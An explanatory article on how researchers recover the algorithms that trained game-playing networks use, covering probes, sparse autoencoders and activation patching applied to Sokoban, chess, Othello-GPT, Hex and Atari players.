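# Recovering the algorithm inside a trained game-playing network from its internal state

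## The network, its internal state and the algorithm to be recovered

A neural network that plays a game turns each position into a move by doing arithmetic on thousands of internal numbers. Anyone with a copy of the network can read all of these numbers at every step, but it is much harder to tell what procedure the arithmetic carries out. The network may search through future moves, react to familiar patterns on the board, or replay a sequence that happens to win, and its designers did not choose which. Researchers try to infer this algorithm from the numbers.

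This work on trained networks belongs to the field of mechanistic interpretability. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts it with an approach that starts from weights that already implement a known algorithm and constrains training so that the network stays related to that algorithm. The best-studied networks that play Sokoban, chess, Othello and Atari games did not start from such weights.

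### What the network takes in and puts out

A policy network takes a game position, encoded as a list of numbers, and outputs a preference over moves, usually one probability per move. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, for instance, the input is an image of 10 by 10 pixels, and the colour of each pixel shows what is in one square.

Between input and output lie layers of simple units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives, x₁, x₂ and so on, by weights w₁, w₂ and so on, adds a constant b, and applies a fixed function φ to the sum:

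activation = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The weights stay fixed after training, whereas the activations change with every position. All the activations at one layer or time step make up a hidden state.

Unlike networks that start afresh at each move, a recurrent network carries part of its hidden state forward. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) describes three operations at each time t. The network extracts features fₜ from what it observes, outputs an action aₜ = π(hₜ) from the hidden state hₜ, and computes the next hidden state hₜ₊₁ = δ(fₜ, hₜ). Anything the network retains about earlier moves must be in h, a long list of unlabelled real numbers.

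Training sets the weights. They begin as random values, and a procedure called gradient descent nudges them, over and over, in whatever direction improves a score. The score can come from several places:

- Reward. The Sokoban player that Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained loses 0.1 points per step, gains 1 for each box on a target, loses 1 for taking a box off again and gains 10 for finishing the level. Training makes an action more probable when it led to more reward than the network had predicted.
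- Self-play. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learned from games against itself and never saw a human game, as McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, explain.
- Game records. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network to continue lists of Othello moves.

None of these signals describes a method of play. They grade moves or results, so training can produce any set of weights that scores well. Li and colleagues found that before training, their network's top choice was an illegal Othello move 93.29% of the time. Training on 20 million games changed only the weights and cut this rate to 0.01%. A version trained without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time, so the network had not simply memorised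 its games.

### Four kinds of player

The Sokoban network comes from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019). In Sokoban, the player must push boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network has no built-in planning procedure. It runs a stack of three recurrent layers three times per move, which gives nine layers of computation in sequence. Each layer is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small set of weights to every square of the grid and its neighbours. After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of test levels. The copy that Taufeeque and colleagues trained has 1.29 million weights, and its hidden state holds 64 numbers per square in each layer, or 19,200 in all.

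Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a separate program that explores sequences of moves and uses the network to evaluate them. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy network without the search, so any look-ahead must happen within a single pass through the network's 15 layers. The network has 109 million weights and, without search, reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

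Othello-GPT, the network of Li and colleagues, receives the moves so far as a list of squares and predicts the next one. It never sees a board, and nobody told it the rules. It learned to prefer legal moves but was not trained to win. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) point out in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that, unlike AlphaZero, the version they examined learned from legal moves picked at random.

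Leela and Othello-GPT are both transformers. In a transformer, each item of the input (a square for Leela, a past move for Othello-GPT) has its own list of activations, called the residual stream. Attention heads carry information from one item's list to another's, and small sub-networks process each list separately. Both add their results to the values already in the list.

Atari-style games are the smallest cases. Koul and colleagues worked with recurrent networks for six of them. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates that playing Pong well depends on about five quantities (the ball's position and velocity, and the paddle's height), compared with 15 to 25 for Breakout and more than 40 for Space Invaders. These estimates come from an analysis of the games, not from measurements on networks.

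### Why researchers use games

The rules of a game are exact, so a short program can compute facts about any position, such as which squares are empty, which moves are legal and whether a king is in check. Researchers can therefore test a guess about what an activation represents on as many positions as they like. The standard Sokoban collection has 900,000 training levels, and Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles. Researchers can also easily remove one piece, run the network again and compare the results.

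Games also come with candidate algorithms. People have written chess engines by hand for decades, so researchers know what kind of reasoning to look for, which Jenner and colleagues give as a reason to study chess. McGrath and colleagues used the human chess concepts, from passed pawns to king safety, that existing engines already contain in a form a computer can evaluate.

However, we can know how a game works without knowing how a trained network plays it. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) argue that nobody can verify an explanation of a system without independent knowledge of how it works, and that we lack this knowledge for trained networks. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 console in software, matching a reference emulator byte for byte on 64 games, so that researchers could test explanation methods on a complex machine with a known mechanism. This mechanism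 is the console's, so researchers would still not know how a network playing on it works.

They were motivated by a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the microprocessor design behind that console. Jonas and Kording had perfect data on the chip, but their methods produced structure that looked meaningful and missed how the processor is organised. A complete record of a network's activations could mislead in the same way.

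### What counts as an algorithm

An algorithm, in the sense that matters here, is a set of variables together with a rule for computing each variable from the others. Take Pong, with the ball at horizontal position x and height y, moving at velocity (vₓ, v_y), and the paddle at height p in column X. One algorithm computes where the ball will arrive and steers towards that height:

target = y + v_y · (X − x) / vₓ
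move up if target is above p, down if it is below

(This ignores bounces off the walls.) A simpler algorithm sets target = y, so the paddle follows the ball's present height. Both algorithms press the same button whenever the ball's present height and arrival height are on the same side of the paddle, which may be most of the time. They are still different algorithms, because the simpler one has no variable for the arrival height.

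By this definition the network is already an algorithm, with every activation as a variable and every weighted sum as a rule. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls such a description trivial because it doesn't explain what the activations represent. A useful description has far fewer variables, each with a meaning in the game, and still predicts what the network does.

Even a small, accurate description can mislead. Koul and colleagues converted recurrent Atari players into finite-state machines, which are diagrams of a limited number of memory states with an action attached to each, and then merged states to get the smallest equivalent machine. The machine for their perfect Pong player had only 3 memory states and 10 distinct observations, which made the player look as if it reacted to the screen and hardly needed a memory.

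*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020) examines the machines before their states were merged. One Pong machine had 383 states, and its next state never depended on the screen, so it played a fixed sequence of actions. The minimised version had 3 states, all of which branched on the screen. Both versions scored the maximum of 21. In all seven Atari games they tried, Danesh and colleagues could remove every response to the screen without lowering the score, although a person watching any of these players would have said that it was following the ball or dodging the enemy. A fixed sequence works in these games because they were deterministic, and the method ran into limits on more random problems.

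### Three questions about one chess move

The neuroscientist David Marr separated questions of this kind into three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) traces the scheme to his 1976 paper with Tomaso Poggio and his 1982 book. A 2024 paper by He, Achterberg and colleagues illustrates it with a cash register. The computational level describes what the register computes, which is addition. The algorithmic level describes how it represents numbers and the steps it uses to add them. For example, it might use decimal digits, adding from the right and carrying when a sum passes nine. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out these steps, such as gears or silicon.

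A chess puzzle that Jenner and colleagues use shows how the levels differ. White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The computational-level description is not in dispute, because a network that solves the puzzle outputs the knight move.

At the algorithmic level, look-ahead would reach that move by computing with later ones. It would represent the position after the knight lands, find the forced capture, the rook move and the mate, and raise the knight move's score because the line ends in mate. A local rule would reach the same move by recognising a pattern. For example, training might have produced a rule that adds a large bonus to knight g6 whenever the enemy king, its pawns, the knight and the rook stand in roughly this arrangement, because such arrangements tended to go well in training.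 That rule would not represent the opponent's reply or the mate. Jenner and colleagues give a simpler example, the knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once and which a network could learn to play from its geometry alone.

At the implementation level, the question is which layers, attention heads and activations carry out whichever procedure it is.

One way to distinguish the two procedures is to add a black piece that can capture on h4. The rook move would no longer be mate, so a network using look-ahead would reject the sacrifice, while one using the local rule would still play it unless the rule's pattern happened to cover the new piece. A network with enough patterns could also pass this test, so moves alone seldom show which procedure it uses. Its activations are better evidence, because look-ahead, unlike the local rule, requires activations that represent the later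 rook move and influence the choice of the knight move. Jenner and colleagues report such activations in Leela, but they claim look-ahead only for certain positions, and a network could use both procedures.

Look-ahead is also broader than search. Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. A network that worked out one line of play without comparing it with another would be looking ahead but not searching.

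Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour rather than mechanism. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a hypothetical network trained to imitate a planning program almost perfectly. Their tests measured whether a player copes with new levels, learns from little data and improves with extra computing time, and their Sokoban network did well on all three. This is a reasonable way to assess a player, but it doesn't identify the procedure the player uses. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) opens with the question of whether such a network plans internally or only appears to because of complex learned heuristics.

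The computational level, meaning what the network has to compute, narrows the possible algorithms for Othello-GPT. Whether a move is legal depends only on the current board, so the network does not need look-ahead, and local rules are the natural candidate. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes earlier work that found middle-layer units that respond to the disc patterns that make particular moves legal.

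*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that neural networks blur the line between Marr's levels of algorithm and implementation. In the Sokoban network, for example, a rule that passes a value from one square to the next would be both a step in a procedure and a visible pattern in the weights. The distinction still helps in sorting claims. "This attention head matters" is a claim about implementation that does not specify what the head computes.

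### The steps of the task

1. Researchers find the internal variables, that is, the activations or combinations of activations that stand for something in the game. A common tool is the probe, a small model trained to predict a property such as the content of a square from the activations.
2. They map which variables affect which others by intervention: they change an activation while the network runs and observe what changes downstream. The resulting causal map is a graph of influences without the rules behind them.
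3. They propose an algorithm by supplying a rule for each variable. Several proposals may fit the same map.
4. They read the rules from the weights, as Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, did for part of the Sokoban network.
5. They write the result as a program and compare its moves with the network's, preferably in positions that played no part in the earlier steps.

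## Finding the internal variables that matter

Othello-GPT produces 512 numbers for every move played so far, at each of its eight layers, and none of them has a label.

Examining a network's units one at a time sometimes reveals a variable. However, a network can represent more features than it has units by spreading each feature over many of them, and a single unit then responds to several unrelated things. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, gives this effect, called superposition, as the reason individual units are hard to interpret. Researchers therefore usually look for directions. A direction is a list of weights, one for each activation, and its value in a given position is the weighted sum of the activations. If that sum is high whenever a knight attacks the queen and low otherwise, the direction is a candidate variable of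 the algorithm, even if no single unit shows the same pattern.

### Linear probes

A linear probe looks for the directions that match a property the researcher has chosen in advance. Suppose the property is the content of one Othello square, which can be black, white or empty. The probe has a separate list of weights w for each of the three answers. It multiplies the activations x by these weights, adds up the results and turns the three scores into probabilities:

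score(k) = wₖ · x
P(k) = exp(score(k)) / [exp(score(black)) + exp(score(white)) + exp(score(empty))]

The probe predicts the answer with the highest probability. With 512 activations, it has 3 × 512 = 1,536 weights per square, or 98,304 for the whole board.

To train a probe, researchers run the network on many games, record its activations and compute the correct answers from the rules of the game. Gradient descent then adjusts the probe's weights until it assigns high probability to the correct answers, while the network's own weights stay fixed. Researchers score the probe on positions it wasn't trained on. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, also keep all positions from one game on the same side of the split. Otherwise, some test positions could be near copies of training positions, which could inflate the probe's score.

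The usual score is accuracy. For yes-or-no properties, McGrath and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and rescaled the result to 2 × accuracy − 1, so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect probe gives 1. For properties with a numerical value, such as an engine's evaluation of a position, they used

r² = 1 − Σ(true value − prediction)² / Σ(true value − average)²

which is 1 for exact predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average.

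### Did the network do the work, or the probe?

A probe's high accuracy can still be unimpressive, because simple guesses are often right. About 53% of squares are empty in the positions Li and colleagues tested, so a probe that always answers "empty" is right that often. Nanda and colleagues reached 61.8% accuracy without using the network, by guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game.

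A deeper difficulty is that the input already contains the answer. The moves of an Othello game determine the board, so a sufficiently powerful probe could work out the board from a copy of the move list. McGrath and colleagues use information theory to show that no layer can contain information that was missing from the input. A layer can only make information easier to extract. Researchers therefore need to show that the network did this, and they have several ways to do so.

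One control is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. Random layers preserve some information about the moves, so this probe does better than chance, and only the trained network's improvement over it in probe accuracy counts as evidence. McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw input to see what the layers added.

Another check is to give the probe a meaningless task. McGrath and colleagues trained probes to predict random numbers, because a probe that succeeded would be exploiting the large number of activations. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, a 2022 study of the board game Hex, Lovering, Forde and colleagues moved every cell of the board to a random new place, using the same rearrangement for all boards. The shuffled boards hold the same information, but their patterns mean nothing in Hex. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on real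 boards minus its accuracy on shuffled ones.

Researchers also restrict the probe itself. A linear probe can only add up activations, so it cannot carry out most of the rules of a game on its own. McGrath and colleagues restricted theirs further by choosing the weights that minimise

average of (w · x + b − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

where c is the true value of the property. The λ term pushes most weights to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small part of the 16,384 activations in each layer of AlphaZero's network.

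A low score from a sparse probe may reflect the limit on its weights rather than a gap in what the network represents. McGrath and colleagues imagine a set of units, one per square, that each become active when the opponent's queen is on that square and can be taken. A sparse probe might keep weights only for the squares where queens are most often taken, and so miss the other cases even though the network represents them too.

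### Available information and used information

A probe that passes these checks shows that a weighted sum of the activations at one layer gives the property, and that training the network made this possible. It doesn't show that any later layer computes that sum.

The probe may also have found a different property that is correlated with the intended one. Suppose that queens that can be taken usually stand far from friendly pieces. A probe for "the queen can be taken" might then read a direction that represents the queen's isolation. Fresh test positions would not expose the error, because the two properties are correlated there too. McGrath and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish a concept from a property correlated with it.

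Testing whether the network uses a variable requires an intervention, which is difficult in chess because changing one concept can change another. If a queen shields its king from attack and cannot legally move away, editing the position to change whether the queen can be taken also changes whether the king is in check. Editing the activations instead avoids this, but it may put the network into a state that never occurs in play, where its output means little.

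### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues used probes on a large scale in 2021. Many of their concepts came from the chess engine Stockfish 8, whose evaluation adds up separate scores for material, mobility, threats and so on. They wrote another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. For each concept they trained probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at each of the network's 20 layers and at many stages of a training run of one million steps. This gave a grid for each concept showing when in training, and where in the network, a linear probe could recover it.

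Many concepts became easier to recover at around 32,000 training steps, when the network's choice of moves was also changing fast. Stockfish's total score was barely recoverable early on. Recovery began to improve after 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000, with r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. A second training run gave similar results. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, stayed hard to recover throughout training.

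Probe scores for threats and material balance peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers either use this information and discard it or store it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. A researcher who probed only the last layer would have missed these variables.

Probes became steadily better from layer to layer at detecting whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign that the network looks at least one move ahead. This is plausible, but the probes only show that something in the network correlates with the threat, and a set of local rules for common mating patterns would correlate with it too.

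In 12 test positions, the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was far too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can leave out an imminent capture because its search will find it, but AlphaZero's network has to account for the capture in advance. The network therefore seems to hold a quantity that is related to Stockfish's score but differs from it systematically.

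Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues report lower scores in a more recent chess study, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). They probed for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts, in a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without search. Accuracy reached about 85% in the early layers and fell to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. When they tested the same probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, the accuracy of their best type of probe fell by 4 to 11 percentage points. They conclude that the deeper layers drift away from human concepts and that the network relies on memorised patterns.

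The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. A drop in later layers has the same two explanations as in AlphaZero, and neither implies that the network lacks the concept. The data were also scarce. The chess positions came from a collection of 1,500, and the Chess960 set had 240. The most flexible probe scored 57% to 67% on ordinary chess, while the sparse linear probe scored 77% to 86%. A more flexible probe should extract at least as much, so this one probably had too few examples to learn from.

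### Comparing probes with play in Hex

Lovering and colleagues checked probes against behaviour in the game of Hex. Two players take turns filling hexagonal cells on a board, and whoever connects their own two edges with an unbroken chain wins. Players learn a few useful patterns. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of those cells, the player fills the other and the pieces connect.

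The study examined an AlphaZero-style player on a 9 by 9 board at 21 stages of training. For each pattern, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards for the probes, some with the pattern and some with its pieces scattered at random. They also built 100 boards on which the player wins if it answers the opponent's moves as the pattern requires and loses otherwise. The two tests can give different results, because a probe can succeed on a pattern that the player never exploits.

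By the end of training, the player used all the connecting patterns to win, and probes recovered them with good selectivity. Both the probes and the player did worse on dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them. The player wasted moves on these cells in about a quarter of the relevant tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that training did little to correct this because a wasted move doesn't change the result of a game that is already decided.

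It was less expected that play improved before probe accuracy did. AlphaZero combines its network with a tree search. The search found the right replies first, and training the network to imitate the search then brought the patterns into its activations. Probes worked best in the final layers for patterns that decide the game immediately, and in the middle layers for patterns that help only in the long run.

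Probes detected two of the edge patterns easily, but they did nearly as well on shuffled boards, perhaps because a pattern tied to the edge can appear in only a few places. Without the shuffled-board control, raw accuracy would have made these patterns look like some of the best-represented concepts in the network. Lovering and colleagues compared two sets of scores, but they did not test whether failing to represent a pattern on a particular board causes the network to make a mistake on that board.

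### The board inside Othello-GPT

In chess and Hex, researchers took their concepts from human players. Othello-GPT, a network with 25.3 million weights, shows how much can depend on that choice. Li and colleagues looked for the board state in its activations by labelling each square black, white or empty, as any person would.

Linear probes did badly. They got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, compared with about 27% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then tried a non-linear probe, which has a layer of its own units:

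P = softmax(W₁ · ReLU(W₂ · x))

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. This probe got only 1.7% of squares wrong at the best layer. On the untrained network it did hardly better than the linear probe, so it wasn't simply working out the board from the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

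Nanda and colleagues changed the labels for each square to "mine" (a disc belonging to the player to move), "yours" (the opponent's disc) and "empty". Othello-GPT predicts moves for Black and White in turn, and with these labels the rules are the same for both players. A linear probe using them was wrong on only 0.4% of squares.

A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The colour of a disc, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

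colour = m × t

No weighted sum of m and t equals this product, because the effect of m on colour reverses whenever the turn changes. If the network stores m, a linear probe for colour can find the empty squares but does no better than chance on the colour of the discs. With 53% of squares empty, its accuracy would be 53 + 47/2, or about 76%. Nanda and colleagues measured 75% for linear colour probes. A non-linear probe can compute the product, which explains why Li and colleagues needed one.

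| Labels | Probe | Study | Lowest error at any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | Li and colleagues | 20.4% |
| Black, white, empty | Non-linear | Li and colleagues | 1.7% |
| Black, white, empty | Linear | Nanda and colleagues | 25.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Non-linear | Nanda and colleagues | 1.3% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | Nanda and colleagues | 0.4% |

The two papers' controls are harder to compare because they were evidently set up differently. Linear probes on an untrained network were right on 71% to 73% of squares for Li and colleagues but only 34% to 37% for Nanda and colleagues, which is worse than always answering "empty". This does not affect the main result, which compares the two sets of labels on the same trained network.

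*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes also do better with relative labels than with colours in newly trained networks, including one with a single layer. Zhang trained a smaller network on a 6 by 6 board, where linear probes reached 98.0% with relative labels and 75.5% with colours. Non-linear probes added at most half a percentage point with relative labels. On the original network, Cao and colleagues reached 99.4% with an ordinary linear probe at layer 5 and 99.2% with one that has only 56,582 weights because it shares them between squares.

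To test whether the network uses this board, Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations along the probe's directions to turn one player's disc into the other's, then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. It averaged 2.72 errors per position without the push and 0.10 with it, so the directions the probe found affect the network's moves.

The network also represents variables other than the board state. Nanda and colleagues found another direction for each square, which shows whether the latest move flipped the disc there. They found that, from about move 30 onwards, the network's top moves were often all legal at an earlier layer than the first one where probes got all 64 squares right. Near the end of a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler calculation may be enough to find them. An algorithm that always computes the full board before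 finding legal moves would not accurately describe what the network does in those positions.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A probe can only find what someone has thought of looking for, and the history of Othello-GPT shows how easily people choose the wrong thing. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It tries to rebuild each list of activations from a few items in a large dictionary of directions, in the hope that each item will stand for one thing. Zhang's version works like this:

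zᵢ = eᵢ · x + bᵢ
hᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ is above a threshold θᵢ, otherwise 0
x̂ = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + c

Each dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, hᵢ is the strength of that feature in the present position, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights eᵢ, the directions, the thresholds and the constants. A common aim is to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few features. Zhang replaced the first term with the network's error in predicting moves when it runs on x̂ instead of x.

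A transcoder uses the same formulas to predict the output of one of the transformer's small sub-networks from that sub-network's input. Each feature links a pattern the sub-network responds to with what the sub-network adds to the residual stream. This makes transcoders useful for tracing pathways, as researchers have done in chess networks.

Zhang trained both kinds for each of the six layers of the 6 by 6 network, with dictionaries of 8,192 features for 128 activations. Most features never became active. In the first layer's transcoder, 543 did, with about 14 active at a time. With any one of these replacements in place, the network's accuracy at picking legal moves stayed within 0.33 percentage points of the original 99.62%, so the features kept nearly all the information the network uses to pick legal moves.

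They arrive without names, however, and this is where the rules of the game help. Zhang described every position with about 700 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a square holds an opponent's disc, whether the last move flipped it or whether someone has already played there. For each feature, a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions about these facts, then had to predict when the feature was active. Zhang scored the trees by F1:

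F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of predicted activations that occur, and recall is the share of real activations that the tree predicts. One transcoder feature in the first layer was active as long as nobody had played on either of two particular squares, and this rule had a perfect score. A feature in the fifth layer was active when the opponent held a certain square. That rule had an F1 of 0.959, and it fits the relative labels that work better for the probes.

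Such clear cases become rare in the later layers. The share of transcoder features with an F1 above 0.99 fell from 58.1% in the first layer to 1.8% in the last, and the share of autoencoder features fell from 35.8% to 6.8%. Most last-layer transcoder features still scored above 0.90, but often only with trees so deep that Zhang does not consider them really understandable. Zhang attributes part of the problem to the list of facts, which lacked a suitable description for 13% to 20% of features.

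Even the high scores may overstate how well the rules work in ordinary play, because Zhang chose equal numbers of positions where a feature was active and inactive. If a feature is active in 1% of positions, a rule that catches all of these but also wrongly fires in 1% of the others would have an F1 above 0.99 on a balanced sample. In ordinary play, about half of its detections would be false alarms.

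*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* skips the dictionary and fits trees directly to the network's own units. According to Zhang, the trees described nearly half the units in one layer of the full-size network well (r² above 0.7). Zhang attributes the lower scores to superposition and says sparse features remove it. This may be right, but the two studies used different networks and different measures.

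Because the Othello board is known, researchers can also measure how much of it a dictionary recovers. Cao and colleagues use two metrics from earlier work. For coverage, they take each possible fact about a square (mine, yours or empty), find the single feature that best predicts it, and average the F1 scores. For reconstruction, they label each feature with the facts it predicts with at least 95% precision, then rebuild the whole board from the labels of all active features.

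Results vary widely with the type of autoencoder. Cao and colleagues compared eight types with roughly the same number of active features, and reconstruction F1 ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. Differences in training may explain some of the gap, since they took five of the eight from earlier work. They also cite a 2024 report by Huben and colleagues, whose autoencoder found only 9 of 180 board features. A linear probe recovers 99.4% of the squares from the layer Cao and colleagues used, so the network may still represent parts of the board that an autoencoder misses.

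## Mapping what affects what by intervening on the network

Researchers use probes and sparse dictionaries to find candidate variables. They then intervene on different parts of the network to learn which of these variables it uses and how one influences another. A causal map combines the results of many such interventions.

### Activation patching

The most common intervention, activation patching, replaces an activation with the value it has in a different position. Take again the chess puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6 and the rook mate on h4. Jenner and colleagues proceed as follows:

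1. They choose two positions. The clean one is the puzzle itself. The corrupted one differs in a single detail, here on the square h6, which makes the knight move a bad one.
2. They run the network on both positions and store the activations.
3. They run it on the clean position again, but at one layer and one square they overwrite the activations with those from the corrupted run. The later layers then compute as usual.
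4. They measure how far the network's preference for the knight move has dropped.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 for every layer and square. With 15 layers and 64 squares, this takes 960 patched runs per puzzle.

For step 4 they use the log odds of the move, where p is its probability:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))
effect = log odds in the clean run − log odds in the patched run

A move with a probability of 50% has log odds of 0. If patching lowers the log odds by 1.88, the probability falls to 1 / (1 + e^1.88), or 13%.

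A large effect means that the patched activations held information about the clean position that the network relies on for its choice. A small effect is harder to interpret, because patching changes only what differs between the two positions. Patching an activation that is the same in both runs has no effect, however much the network depends on it.

In this puzzle, the square with the strongest effect changes from layer to layer. In an early layer it is h6, the only square where the two inputs differ. In the middle layers, h4, where the rook will give mate, becomes important. In the late layers g6 dominates, because the network computes each move's score only from the final activations on the move's starting and ending squares.

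These measurements link places in the network to the move. To link internal variables to each other, researchers measure a later activation instead of the output, or change one connection and leave the rest alone. Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, used a method of this kind called path patching, which can isolate, for example, the first layer's direct effect on the third, excluding its effect through the second.

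### Ablation and steering

Ablation means removing a part's contribution to see what the network does without it. The simplest way is to set the part's output to zero. Researchers can also replace the output with its average over many positions, or with its value on another input. Du prefers the last option, called resampling ablation, which is the same operation as activation patching.

Steering turns a variable up or down. If a feature has activation a and direction d, researchers change the residual stream h to

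h + α · a · d

Setting α = −1 removes the feature's contribution, α = 1 doubles it, and α = −2 reverses its sign without changing its magnitude.

### Choices that change the map

Setting an activation to zero can put the network into a state that never occurs in play. Patching instead copies in the activation from a real run on a second position, so the resulting map depends on which position is used. If the two boards are very different, almost every activation differs and the map shows nothing specific. A crude change, such as adding an enemy pawn that attacks the square a piece is about to move to, is also unhelpful, because a simple local rule would respond to it as look-ahead would.

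Jenner and colleagues used a weak chess network, Little Demon 2, with only 390,000 weights, to automate the search for subtle changes. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred altered boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept boards on which Leela's probability for the original move fell below 10% while the weak network's log odds for it dropped by no more than 0.2. They then chose the remaining board that changed the weak network's output least.

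The metric matters as well. The probabilities of all moves add up to 1, so the log odds of one move depend on its rivals. If s is a move's score and only moves A and B have a realistic chance, then

log odds of A = s(A) − s(B)

A patch that lowers the score of B therefore raises the log odds of A, even if it doesn't affect how A's score is computed. For this reason, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) measures the change in the move's own score. Probabilities can also mislead, because the drop of 1.88 that takes a move from 50% to 13% takes a move at 99% only to about 94%.

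If two parts of a network supply the same information, removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found an example in a newer Leela network. In one position, White's queen can give mate on h7 because a bishop on d3 protects that square. Three features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7, and their directions are nearly parallel. Removing any one of them had only a weak effect.

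Blocking the flow from d3 to h7 in all three features lowered the probability of the mating move only from 28.75% to 23.35%. Without the bishop, the move would lose the queen, so other routes probably still carried the information about the bishop. Lin and colleagues then subtracted twice each feature's contribution, and the probability fell to 0.7%. This shows that the direction matters, but it overstates how much the network normally relies on the three features, because subtracting twice a feature's contribution reverses it.

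Even with a fixed method, a single network can have several maps. Litman studied Maia-3, a chess network that imitates human players and takes a skill rating as part of its input. He ablated each of its 128 attention heads at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, then computed the average depth of the effect:

centre = Σ (layer × |change in the move's score|) / Σ |change in the move's score|

For knight forks that attack the king and queen, the centre of the effect moved 0.88 layers deeper in the eight-layer network as the rating rose from lowest to highest. One early head contributed about the same amount throughout. Two later heads grew four to eight times stronger and accounted for 30% of the total effect at the highest rating. The network's weights were the same at every rating, so a map that is correct for a weak player's rating would be wrong for a strong player's.

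Litman found that the shift did not simply follow the network's growing confidence in good moves. The centre for blunders also moved deeper as the rating rose, even though blunders became less likely. Longer solutions did not shift further either, since mates in one, two and three moves gave overlapping results.

### Look-ahead in Leela

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions in which simple local rules would probably fail. Each of their 900,000 Lichess puzzles has one winning move and a recorded best line for both sides. They count every turn as a move, so the first and third moves belong to the player and the second to the opponent. A puzzle stayed in the set if it met three conditions:

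- Little Demon 2 gave none of the player's moves a probability above 10%.
- Leela gave every one of them at least 50%.
- Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was more or less forced.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The study is therefore largely about sacrifices, and the effects it found are weaker in the other puzzles. The filter removes only puzzles that a very small network can solve, so Leela could still solve some of the remaining ones with a larger set of local rules.

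Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solves, because when it gets one wrong, researchers can't tell which of many lines to look for. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) later found similar but somewhat smaller effects in puzzles where the late layers override a correct move.

The main result is that patching the third move's target square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues set aside that square, the first move's target and the corrupted square, and found the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle. Those maxima averaged only 0.55.

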